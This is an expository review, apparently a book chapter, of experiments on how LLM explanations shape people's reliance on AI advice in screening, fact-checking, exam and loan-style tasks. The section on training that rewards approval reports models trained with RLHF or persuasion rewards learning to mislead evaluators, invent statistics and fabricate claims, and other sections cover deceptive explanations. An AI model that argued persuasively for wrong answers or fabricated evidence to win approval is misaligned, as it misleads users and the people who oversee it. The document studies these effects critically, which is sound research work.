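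### Screening proposals from health ventures

Unlike the exam questions, many decisions that people now make with an LLM's help, such as which grant applicants deserve a closer look, have no answer key. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment that tested explanations on one such decision with MIT Solve, a program that funds social ventures. 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries to a competition on global health equity were good enough to advance to the next round.

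GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry and named the criteria that a failed entry did not meet. Screeners worked without AI, with the recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Each screener worked in two of these three conditions, assigned at random.

On objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, the rationale made no significant difference to whether screeners followed GPT-4's recommendation. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgment, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. The effect was similar for experts and community screeners. This fits the idea from the comparison with heatmaps that a written explanation is less dangerous when readers can check it. Screeners can look up a fact in the application, but they have no such way to check GPT-4's claim that a proposal isn't innovative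 enough.

Whether following the advice led to better decisions is a separate question, and the researchers' answer has changed over three versions of the paper:

| Version | AI help compared with none | Explained advice compared with bare advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 working paper | Screeners were 9 points more likely to fail an entry | Followed more often on subjective criteria |
| 2025 conference paper | Better screening with either kind of advice | Followed more often, with no gain in quality |
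| 2026 version | Better screening with bare advice only | Followed more often, with more good entries rejected |

The 2024 version emphasizes how people used the advice. In its mouse-tracking data, screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's recommendations to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule them, especially when they had a rationale to read. The researchers saw this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but screeners may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

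The second version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. People screened better with AI advice than without it, but adding rationales to the advice did not improve quality further. Lane and colleagues also warn that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

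The newest version is more negative. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Screeners were especially likely to follow an explained recommendation to reject, so they turned down more entries that an expert panel thought should advance. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly overruling the AI. The paper attributes this to people reading the persuasive text instead of checking the entry for themselves.

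All three versions describe 228 evaluators and the same competition, so the change in the conclusion probably comes from new analysis rather than new data, which is a reason to treat the latest conclusion as tentative. The lasting finding is that rationales increased compliance without improving decisions. It is less certain that they led to worse decisions than advice alone, because an improvement over unaided screeners in one group and none in the other doesn't show that the two groups differ.

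The effect is also modest overall. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the new version, reports roughly 75 percent agreement with the LLM in both AI conditions and 54 percent among unaided screeners. Most of the AI's influence therefore came from the recommendation itself, and the extra effect of the rationale was concentrated in certain decisions, notably rejections. According to the same summary, four experts provided the benchmark for a correct decision, so a "wrongly" rejected venture is one those experts would have advanced, and nobody yet knows whether it would have succeeded.

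Explanations may influence rejections more than approvals because a rejection is easy to justify and its harm is hard to see. A lender eventually learns which approved borrowers default but seldom learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. If explanations mainly make people more willing to reject, the resulting mistakes may never appear in the lender's records.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

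Explanations can increase people's agreement with a model without increasing their errors. ChatGPT-5's comments on law-school logic questions helped students accept more of its correct answers and recover from more of its mistakes. Step-by-step reasoning helped physicians diagnose radiology cases more accurately than an answer alone did.

There is also some evidence that explanations help doctors judge how confident to be. The physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues were no more accurate with GPT-4V's text than with the prediction alone, but DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. Laypeople in the same study often became more confident with explanations whether or not the AI was correct. Doctors who know when to be unsure can order another test or ask a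 colleague, so better-judged confidence could prevent harm even if the first diagnosis is no better.

The largest reported gain comes from a small study in *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judging how much members of a network trust one another. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions drawn from Advogato, an online community whose members rated each other. For each question, the volunteers saw part of the network and estimated how much one member trusted another. Reasoning written by an LLM raised their accuracy by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent.

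The study cannot show how much of that gain came from the explanation rather than the answer, because the questions without an explanation came with no AI help. Wang and colleagues hid the LLM's final answer in the explained version so that people would read carefully, but reasoning that leads up to an answer often reveals it. Participants may have done better because they could work out what the LLM had answered. Everyone also saw each question twice, once in each version, so practice could have affected the results. The study is better evidence that LLM help can be useful on an unfamiliar task than that an explanation helps more than an answer alone.

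### An old effect made stronger

In earlier experiments, such as those by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept predictions, whether right or wrong, so the basic effect doesn't require an LLM.

LLM text seems to influence people's judgments more than post-hoc explanations do. Comparing effect sizes across experiments is risky because the tasks, the people and the accuracy of the AI all differ. In the loan study by He and colleagues, for instance, a dashboard of post-hoc methods raised the acceptance of wrong predictions by about 15 points, far more than ChatGPT's paragraphs did in the trivia experiment. Comparisons within one study are safer. When laypeople judged photographs of moles, adding a heatmap to the prediction barely changed their accuracy, while GPT-4V's text moved it by several points in both directions.

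The break-even points for LLM text can be put side by side:

| Experiment | Gain when the AI was right | Loss when the AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, without sources | 11.0 | 4.6 | 29% |
| Khanna and colleagues | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% |
| Kim and colleagues, with sources | 6.5 | 8.7 | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues, laypeople | 4.8 | 6.5 | 58% |

All four are below the accuracy most organizations would demand before using an AI, so explanations will tend to look helpful in a trial that counts only correct decisions, even when they make people worse at catching errors. This trade-off existed with classifiers too, but it attracted less attention because post-hoc explanations usually changed average accuracy very little. In one exception, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a classifier's explanations added 2.8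 percentage points to dermatologists' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles. That is close to the 3.3 points that GPT-4o's explanations added for the medical students.

Unlike running SHAP, asking an LLM for an explanation can change its answer, so in everyday use it may affect both the reader and the accuracy of the advice. These experiments deliberately exclude the effect on accuracy by holding the AI's answer fixed and varying only what the reader sees.

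In Akimitsu's test on economics problems, asking for a complete explanation raised LLM accuracy from 49 to 56 percent. If readers responded as they did to Theta's answers without sources, they would be right 44.0 percent of the time with bare answers from an AI that is right 49 percent of the time. Adding explanations would raise this to 47.1 percent if the AI's accuracy stayed the same, and to 51.4 percent if its accuracy rose to 56 percent. More than half of the total gain would come from better answers. This calculation combines economics problems with trivia, so the exact numbers mean little. But a company that compares bare and explained answers from a live LLM would see only the total gain, and could mistake the effect of better answers for better judgment by its users.

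## Persuasive wording that does not track correctness

A SHAP value of −0.11 has no tone, although a designer can draw it in red or leave it off the chart. An LLM can state the same reason flatly or passionately, and a different instruction is enough to change the tone.

Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o predict whether a high-school student would pass a class. The student studied 5 to 10 hours a week, had never failed a class and had missed school twice. GPT-4o predicted a pass under all three prompts, and the student's actual chance of passing was the same each time, but the explanations differed in how certain they sounded. When the prompt simply asked for an explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the study hours were "within a reasonable range". When the prompt asked for a persuasive style, it called the student "poised for success". When the prompt asked for "a propaganda and logical fallacies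 style", it wrote that the student was "destined to pass" and that any doubt would be "a baseless attack".

Marusich and colleagues claim that LLMs can adjust how persuasive an explanation is without any change in the model's confidence, so how convincing an explanation sounds may not match how likely the prediction is to be right. Their prompts show that this is possible. Other evidence is needed to show how large the mismatch is when nobody asks for propaganda, and whether stronger wording changes what people decide.

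### A theorem about false facts

For support, they cite *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proves a lower limit on how often certain language models state falsehoods. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. It assumes that the model's training documents contain no errors.

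Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. Arbitrary facts that were not in the training data keep appearing in real text. A calibrated model must therefore also generate new statements of this kind, and since nothing in its training data shows which are true, nearly all of them will be false.

To estimate how often unseen facts come up, they count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If many facts appear only once, there are probably many more that the data missed. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

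rate of false statements ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 · *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents, each with one fact, and *M* is the number of facts that appear once, divided by *n*. *F* is the number of true facts of this kind and *H* is the number of similar statements that are false. Suppose a model learns from a million documents and 200,000 of the facts appear once. Then *M* is 0.20 and the last term is 0.007. If the model is perfectly calibrated and false statements vastly outnumber true ones, at least 19 percent of its statements of this kind will be false.

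The formula does not cover tone or persuasion. "Calibrated" here describes how often a model generates a statement, not whether its wording matches its certainty. The theorem also hardly applies to a paragraph about a loan, which mostly discusses details in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must invent details about a document in its prompt, because anyone can check the output against the document. They also warn against concluding that false statements are inevitable, since further training can reduce them, though it makes the model less calibrated. *Innovation* (2026) derives additional lower bounds, but these too apply only to the rate of false statements.

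*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) comes closer to the claim about wording. It extends the analysis to models that answer prompts and describes their errors as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". None of three popular LLMs gave the right title or year when asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. A reader who didn't know the dissertation would have had little reason to doubt any of the answers. The paper offers an argument about why models make errors, but it doesn't measure how readers respond to them.

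### Confidence that readers never see

An explanation would track correctness if its wording reflected the probability the model assigned to its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does. They recorded the probability an LLM assigned to its answer to a question, then had the LLM explain the answer. In their first experiment, 122 people read the question and the explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

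The table shows how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| LLM and type of question | The LLM's own probability | People's estimate from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 74.6% | 60.2% |
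| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78.1% | 59.2% |

The models had useful information about which of their answers were doubtful, and their explanations conveyed little of it.

In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers told the LLMs to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of their answers, whatever the real probability. They also varied the length of the explanations. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the LLM, and the shortest had about nine, just enough to state the answer and how sure the LLM was. People were more confident when the stated certainty was higher and when the explanation was longer. But they separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well with long explanations (54 percent of the time) and with the shortest (57 percent).

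In one example, the stated doubt had little to do with the answer. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it made up a reason for doubt, writing that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Wording can be more informative than this. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses in which the stated certainty matched the model's probability. With these responses, people's confidence was closer to the LLM's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because few of them knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Well-matched wording might help a loan officer more, because the only alternative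 to a doubtful "approve" is to reject.

### Three degrees of persuasion, tested on decisions

Steyvers and colleagues mainly measured how confident people felt, while Marusich and colleagues measured what people decided. Marusich's team recruited 320 people online and divided them into eight groups of 40. Half of the groups judged whether students would pass a class. The others judged whether people in census data earned more than $108,000 a year, which is roughly the dataset's 1994 threshold of $50,000 adjusted for inflation.

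Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about each case. For each task, one group saw nothing else, and the other three also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and people could answer only once it was complete. Each person practised on six cases, then decided 20 more and learned after every decision whether it was right. GPT-4o's predictions were correct about 68 percent of the time for students and 74 percent for incomes.

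The researchers preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, raise reliance, and make people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. The results did not support the hypotheses about accuracy and confidence. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = .44), and confidence was about equally informative in all of them.

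Reliance differed between conditions (p = .03), but not in the expected order. People followed GPT-4o significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase with persuasive explanations was not quite significant, and reliance seemed to drop back with extremely persuasive ones.

People followed a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. Under the accuracy formula used throughout, if an AI is right 70 percent of the time, people's accuracy stays the same only if their acceptance of its wrong predictions rises 2.3 times as much as their acceptance of its correct ones. If both rose by five percentage points, accuracy would improve by two points, which an experiment with 80 people per condition could easily miss.

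Marusich and colleagues found that acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of correct ones, and in some cases more. They conclude that explanations reduced discernment. That fits the unchanged accuracy, but the analysis was exploratory and they report no significance test for it.

They also counted the people who were more accurate than GPT-4o on the cases they saw:

| Shown with the prediction | People who beat GPT-4o | Share |
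|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 of 80 | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | 25 of 80 | 31.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 of 80 | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 19 of 80 | 23.8% |

Fewer people beat GPT-4o with either kind of persuasive text, but the differences are not significant. Even with the first two rows pooled and the last two pooled, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. Over 20 decisions, a single lucky guess can be enough for someone to beat GPT-4o.

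### Why the strongest wording did not persuade most

The experiment is good evidence that adding an explanation makes people follow an LLM more. It doesn't show that making the explanation more persuasive has the same effect. It also doesn't show that extreme wording backfires, because the neutral and extreme conditions did not differ significantly.

The extreme explanations may simply have been unpersuasive. One opened with "Ladies and gentlemen" and described a 28-year-old executive "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". People took longest to decide in this condition, even though timing began only after the text was complete, perhaps because they were unsure what to make of it.

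The neutral explanations were neutral in style but still supported GPT-4o's prediction. The same executive worked just 28 hours a week, which counts against a high income. The neutral explanation included this fact, followed by the point that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. The experiment therefore compared more and less forceful arguments for a prediction, and none of its conditions tested an explanation that gave both sides equal weight.

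Other evidence suggests that a sober style can be very persuasive. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed more than 200 people correct answers with ordinary explanations and wrong answers with explanations designed to mislead. People reported nearly the same trust in both. Trust in the wrong answers stayed highest when the explanation resembled an expert's, with a neutral tone and authoritative evidence, and fell sharply when the style didn't suit the subject. The study measured reported trust more than decisions, but its results could explain why GPT-4o's plain paragraphs raised reliance and its speeches did not.

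Fan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people crafted misleading post-hoc explanations that fooled experts, so a feature attribution can be manipulated even though it has no tone. Those explanations followed fixed templates, but an LLM can adapt its text to any question and reader.

A conversational style can raise trust too. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask one question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It always gave false information, but its style was more conversational for some participants than for others. People trusted it more when it was conversational, apparently because they were less inclined to see it as a machine without human intuition. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools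 help, researchers find*, a Penn State University report on the study.

Some participants also saw a warning icon, or an optional or compulsory button for checking the information. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. People who chose to check may have been more skeptical from the start. Because everything the assistant told participants was false, the study can't show whether a conversational tone also makes people trust true information more. If it does, the tone would affect people much as explanations do, by raising acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

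### An argument for either verdict

In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o explained its own predictions, but an LLM can also generate an argument for a verdict that someone else has chosen. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3 a news headline followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" and let it complete the sentence, so a single word of the prompt determined which verdict the explanation supported.

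They had 589 people rate headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), see an AI's verdict, and revise their ratings if they wished. Some people saw only the verdict, and others also read GPT-3's explanation. The table shows how wrong verdicts changed belief, in points on that scale:

| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
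| Additional effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

As in the experiments on decisions, the verdict alone had the larger effect, and the explanation added to it. People who scored well on a test of resisting their first, intuitive answer were not significantly less affected.

The paper's title refers to a different comparison, which the researchers had not registered in advance. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Someone who already leans toward the truth has much less to revise after an honest explanation than after a deceptive one, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that false arguments are more convincing. The researchers also had GPT-3 write several explanations for each headline and kept the best, so its typical output might have persuaded fewer people.

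Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations were less convincing when they were logically invalid, meaning that their reasons would not support the verdict even if they were true. Readers can notice a gap in an argument just by reading it, but they need outside knowledge to notice a false premise. Bad logic is therefore a useful warning sign, as long as LLMs keep making logical mistakes when they defend wrong answers.

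### Training that rewards approval

Training on people's preferences may remove that warning sign. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of this training, developers first train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the LLM to score well with it. Raters usually give good ratings to correct answers, but also to wrong answers that look correct. When a question is hard to answer correctly and the rater can't easily check the answer, arguing more persuasively may be the easiest way to score higher.

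Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to show this with human evaluators. They trained one small LLM to answer questions about long stories and articles and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The evaluators judged the models' output from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program.

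| Task and source of the reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general user preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer at first and for the other by the end, which evaluators could easily spot. Afterward, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. In one case, invented statistics convinced an evaluator that a wrong answer was right. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

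This evidence is weaker than it appears. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code for the reading task. The program cut the passages so short that about 87 percent of the training questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the LLM's argument, without the passage, so it could reward the argument's plausibility but not the answer's correctness.

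They repeated the training with general user preferences as the reward, but used full passages, a newer LLM and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original setup. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain models with the other two rewards. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but argue that the experiment can't show how strong this incentive is in normal training. The human results still show that readers approve more wrong answers when the arguments for them improve. The flawed setup also resembles one real situation where raters judge an answer without the information they need to check it. How often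 this happens when companies train chatbots is unknown.

Newer studies also find that training for approval or persuasion changes how models argue. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect rating increased by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. On a benchmark about products for sale, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and literally true statements that mislead. On a benchmark about politics, these rose by 4 to 10 percent.

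In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) made persuasion the explicit goal. They built a game from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. An LLM prosecutor had three turns to convince another LLM, acting as juror, using a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the increase in the juror's estimated probability of conviction. Because the list was fixed, the researchers could identify claims that the prosecutor had made up.

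When a juror started at 10 percent, one small model raised the juror's probability by 49 points before training and by 86 points after it. Made-up claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more in two other settings, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Logical arguments, fabrication and pressure were all associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so the models could learn whichever worked.

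Some of the fabrication was apparently not deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether claims the models had made up were true, versions from later in training were worse at recognizing the same claims as false. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them argue more honestly. The best balance came from combining instructions about acceptable methods, a few examples of honest persuasion, and a penalty for dishonest methods.

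Since the juror was an LLM, the experiment doesn't show that the fabrications would have convinced people. Chatbots also don't normally learn from such a direct reward for persuasion. But a lender that fine-tuned an LLM by rewarding it when loan officers accepted its advice would be using a reward much like the one in Wei and colleagues' game. Rewarding the LLM when its predictions about borrowers turned out to be right would avoid the incentive to persuade, although the lender would have to wait years for some loans to end.

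## Ways of presenting explanations that help readers catch errors

Most LLM explanations support the answer they accompany, so a reader who can't check the answer sees only reasons to accept it. Developers could add arguments against the answer, explain the model's uncertainty, attach sources or lay out the reasoning differently. Researchers have tested several of these designs, with mixed results.

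### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues compared the kinds of text users commonly see with text that argues both sides. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. The participants knew enough science and mathematics to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

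The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only R1's answers. Each of the other groups also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, a post-hoc justification by DeepSeek V3, or V3's arguments both for and against the answer. "False trust" in the table is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The last column is calculated from the first two, on the assumption that people would react the same way to a more accurate AI.

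| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy (AI right 50% of the time) | Accuracy if AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 64.3% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 70.8% |
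| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 66.2% |

Another of the paper's tables offers a check on the second column. It gives recall, which is another name for *a*, the share of right answers accepted, and precision, the share of accepted answers that were right. When half of the answers are right, precision is *a* / (*a* + *w*), so

*w* = *a* · (1 − precision) / precision

For one-sided justifications, a recall of 75.0 percent and a precision of 56.2 percent give a *w* of about 58 percent. The same calculation gives 53 percent for the answer alone, 55 for the trace, 52 for the summary and 47 for two-sided arguments. These values differ by up to 1.3 points from those in the table above, so the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. In both sets of figures, people accepted the fewest wrong answers with two-sided arguments and the most with one-sided justifications.

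In the study by Palod and colleagues, people told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with traces and with two-sided arguments. Discernment, the gap between the first two columns, was 21.0 points with traces and 20.8 with two-sided arguments, compared with 15 or 16 with the other two kinds of text and only 6 with the answer alone. These numbers don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments improved discernment. Traces helped people accept more right answers, while two-sided arguments also helped them reject more wrong ones. When half of the answers are right, these two effects lead to the same accuracy.

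The claim that traces and justifications increased false trust is also wrong by the paper's own definition, because false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. False trust is a poor measure of whether people catch errors. People who read traces accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, but their false trust was five points lower because they accepted more right answers.

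The evidence for two-sided arguments is also uncertain. Readers of these arguments were more accurate than people who saw only the answer (p = .032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than readers of one-sided justifications (p = .017). They did not differ significantly from trace readers in accuracy (p = .933) or in how many wrong answers they accepted (p = .139). They also did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer (p = .156), a gap of about seven percentage points. When Palod and colleagues compared the percentages directly, without adjusting for differences between people and problems, the intervals for even the two significant differences included zero.

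Whether two-sided arguments work better than one-sided justifications also depends on the AI's accuracy. Two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 percentage points and of right answers by 6.3, so they produce more correct decisions only if the AI is right less than about 64 percent of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, two-sided arguments are the better choice up to about 90 percent accuracy. A lender that fears bad loans might therefore prefer them even when the AI is usually right.

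### What the two-sided text contained

One of the problems was an integral that R1 solved correctly. V3's case against the answer listed possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign that would lead to a different option. V3 had not seen R1's working, so it couldn't point to an actual mistake, and a reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether the listed ones matter.

V3's objections may be more specific when the answer is wrong, because V3 can solve many such problems itself. If so, the two-sided text is partly a second opinion and would help less with problems that both models get wrong. Palod and colleagues did not test this.

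Objections can also lead people to misjudge answers they would otherwise have judged correctly. On problems that people said they could solve immediately, those shown two-sided arguments judged 61.5 percent of answers correctly, compared with 80.0 percent for those shown the answer alone. On problems that people said they might solve with more time, the two-sided group did better (64.0 against 47.4 percent). On problems they couldn't solve at all, people who read traces did slightly better than those who read two-sided arguments (58.9 against 56.7 percent). These subgroups are small parts of an already small sample.

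After each problem, people rated whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83.0 percent of one-sided justifications but only 56.5 percent of reasoning traces, although R1 wrote the traces before answering and V3 played no part in the answers it justified. People accepted 86.7 percent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 percent when they found it unhelpful. Yet they were better at judging whether an answer was correct when they found the trace unhelpful, at 66.7 percent compared with 55.8 percent. A confusing trace may usefully warn readers that the model had difficulty with the problem, and a tidy justification written afterward would remove that warning.

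### An LLM that objects to the explanation

Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* that an LLM should challenge the output of SHAP or LIME instead of only turning it into readable prose. Their suggested prompts ask the LLM to point out where SHAP and LIME disagree, mention that SHAP may assume that features are independent, or find a small change in the input that would reverse the prediction.

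In one example, a loan applicant would have been approved with $5,000 more in salary, according to a counterfactual explanation. The LLM would question this explanation and offer alternatives, or warn that the classifier may depend too heavily on a feature tied to bias in its training data.

Suh and colleagues' position paper reports no experiment, and they acknowledge that the prompts still need to be tested. They cite a study in which groups found an LLM devil's advocate useful when deciding whether to follow an AI. They also cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found that designs that force people to think before accepting AI advice helped them decide correctly when the AI was wrong, but that users liked these designs least.

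Many of the suggested objections concern whether SHAP describes the classifier correctly, which doesn't tell a loan officer whether the applicant will repay. An LLM's objections also help readers decide which predictions to reject only if the objections are more frequent or more convincing when the prediction is wrong.

### Choosing which reasons to show

In the first experiment in *From Text to Trust*, 284 people predicted incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a classifier that was right 76 percent of the time on incomes and 62 percent on reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a comment on how each feature might have contributed to the classifier's prediction. Some people saw no comments, some saw all of them at once, and some saw them one by one in random order. Neither way of showing the comments significantly changed accuracy or overreliance.

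The researchers then built an algorithm to choose the comments:

1. It estimates what a person would decide alone and combines this with the classifier's prediction. The result is a target decision, which tends to be more accurate than either.
2. It uses data from earlier participants to predict how each comment would change the chance that the person makes the target decision.
3. It shows the comment with the greatest expected benefit, records whether the person agrees with it, and chooses again.
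4. It stops when no further comment is likely to help.

In a second experiment with 844 people, those who saw the chosen comments accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than those who saw the prediction alone, both for incomes (p = .028) and for reoffending (p = .002). They did not reject significantly more correct predictions. For incomes, they were more accurate than the prediction-alone group (p < .001). For reoffending, they were more accurate than people who saw comments chosen in other ways, but the researchers report no significant gain over the prediction alone.

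People also read fewer comments with this design, averaging 3.0 per income decision, compared with 4.9 when the order was random, and 2.5 per reoffending decision, compared with 4.7. In a follow-up experiment, the groups received equal numbers of comments and accuracy was still higher with the algorithm, so the benefit didn't come only from having less to read. The algorithm also did better than ordering the comments by the features' importance according to LIME.

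The algorithm seems to have worked because of which comments it chose. For income predictions, 51 percent of the comments it showed supported the classifier when the classifier was right, but only 21 percent did when it was wrong. Readers were therefore getting a second predictor's hint, presented as reasons. No group was shown only the target decision, which might have worked as well and would have been more open.

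The same algorithm could push people toward any target. The researchers warn that someone could use it to steer judges toward treating a particular group more harshly. A lender could also use it to steer loan officers toward rejections, and each comment would still look reasonable by itself.

### Explaining why the model is unsure

An explanation can also cover the reasons for the model's doubt. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 people and an AI fact-checker. The AI, Qwen2.5 14B, read a claim and two documents and judged the claim true or false. The researchers measured its uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when "true" and "false" are equally probable. If *p* is the probability of "true", the entropy in bits is

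*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This equals 1 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.47 when *p* is 0.9.

A separate procedure first finds passages in the claim and the documents that agree or conflict and that influence the model's certainty. The LLM then explains the uncertainty by describing how these passages affect it. For example, two documents that contradict each other may make the model less certain. This approach has something in common with an XAI narrative, because the LLM writes about passages that another procedure picked out. Sun, who helped develop the approach, groups it with techniques that use highlighted input to make prose explanations more faithful.

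One group saw these explanations, another saw ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents in the same window. Each person had up to five minutes for each of eight claims and chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research. In a pilot study, people had instead chosen between "true" and "false", and they often read the documents and ignored the AI.

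Warren and colleagues expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance, but their main findings are about how people used the documents. People most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, sure or unsure, and whether or not they saw an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed weak or flawed. People tended to rely on the AI's explanations if they trusted it more and on the documents if they trusted it less.

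People check the evidence when an explanation looks bad, but they have less reason to check when a wrong verdict comes with a convincing explanation.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Simpler designs leave the explanation as it is and make people more cautious. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three of them on 400 people who received advice from GPT-4o:

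| Design | What the reader sees | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | A notice that encourages people to check the answer | Better decisions about when to follow the advice, but only on the LSAT questions |
| Uncertainty highlighting | Marks on words the LLM was unsure about | The smallest effect on reliance, and worse opinions of the advice |
| Implicit answer | Advice that doesn't state the final answer | People relied on themselves more appropriately, but took significantly longer |

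Each person answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, first alone and then with the AI's advice, which could be good or bad. The designs reduced overreliance, but generally by making people follow the advice less often, including when it was good. Explanations usually have roughly the opposite effect. When the AI is fairly accurate, following its advice less often can lower the number of correct decisions.

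Highlighting may have had a weak result because an LLM can give a word a low probability when several others would fit equally well. In a paragraph about loan payments, for example, it might split the probability between "burden" and "strain" even if almost all the likely wordings mean that the payments are high. A reader who takes the highlighted word as a sign of a doubtful fact will check the wrong thing.

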